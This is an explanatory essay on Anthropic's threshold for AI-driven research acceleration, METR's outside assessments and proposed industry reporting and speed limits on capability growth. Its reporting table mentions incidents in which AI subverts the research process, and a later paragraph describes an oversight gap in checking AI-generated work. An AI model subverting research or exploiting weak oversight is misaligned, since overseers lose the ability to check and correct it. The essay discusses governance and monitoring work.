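Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the current version of Anthropic's threshold. To meet it, Anthropic must either have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or "observe or expect" twice the normal pace of progress. In the second case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The last condition makes the rule resemble a test for superexponential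 growth.

The company's statements changed quickly in the autumn. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, which Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) also reported. On 9 November it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

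It is sensible to count expectations, since test scores can show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Measurements are also too uncertain to show exactly when a company's speed-up passes the threshold of two. In August, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than two. METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted figures and thought it plausible that the company had passed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought it probably had not.

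But outsiders would find a company's expectations even harder to check than its measurements. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts. METR had already criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also asked for more leading indicators and pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

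Meeting the threshold also leads to less than one might expect. Anthropic's plans include recording critical development work, using AI to watch for threats from both staff and AI systems, and testing alignment more thoroughly. The company says it can't commit to acting alone on the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company can change the policy whenever it likes, so the policy rests mainly on trust.

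### What companies could report

A rule that covered every company would need comparable measurements from all of them. Chan and colleagues suggest how to divide the work.

| Who | What they could do |
|---|---|
| Companies | Compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research; track AI's role in high-stakes decisions, what AI systems have permission to do, and how researchers spend their time |
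| Governments | Collect sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as industry totals, including incidents in which AI subverts the research process |
| Independent groups | Estimate staff numbers and the use of computing power from public sources; design surveys and time-tracking tools |

Several of these measures concern what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap could widen even if growth stayed exponential, because AI researchers produce more code and experiments to check, while companies may employ fewer people who understand this work. If AI made more of the important decisions and people also found more defects in its work, that would be a reason to act whether or not progress was superexponential.

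Ord proposes that companies report their generation times, which would add a direct measure of how quickly they go round the feedback loop. These reports would reveal a shortening loop before its effects appeared in public test scores. But the measurements are so rough that a rule for detecting a coming singularity would often give the wrong answer.

A limit on how much capability may rise each month, one of the possible restrictions Ord lists, avoids that problem. It depends on the speed of progress, so it would also apply to a constant tenfold speed-up. Someone would have to choose how to measure capability. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has proposed perplexity and asked other companies to publish theirs, but that measure would leave out the later stages of training.

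Any such limit also needs an outside check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says there is no such check on Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to develop better ones. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offer a partial remedy by giving METR the right to disclose whether its findings depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed. A regulator enforcing a speed limit would need to see the evidence itself, which companies could provide through the confidential reporting that Chan and colleagues propose.
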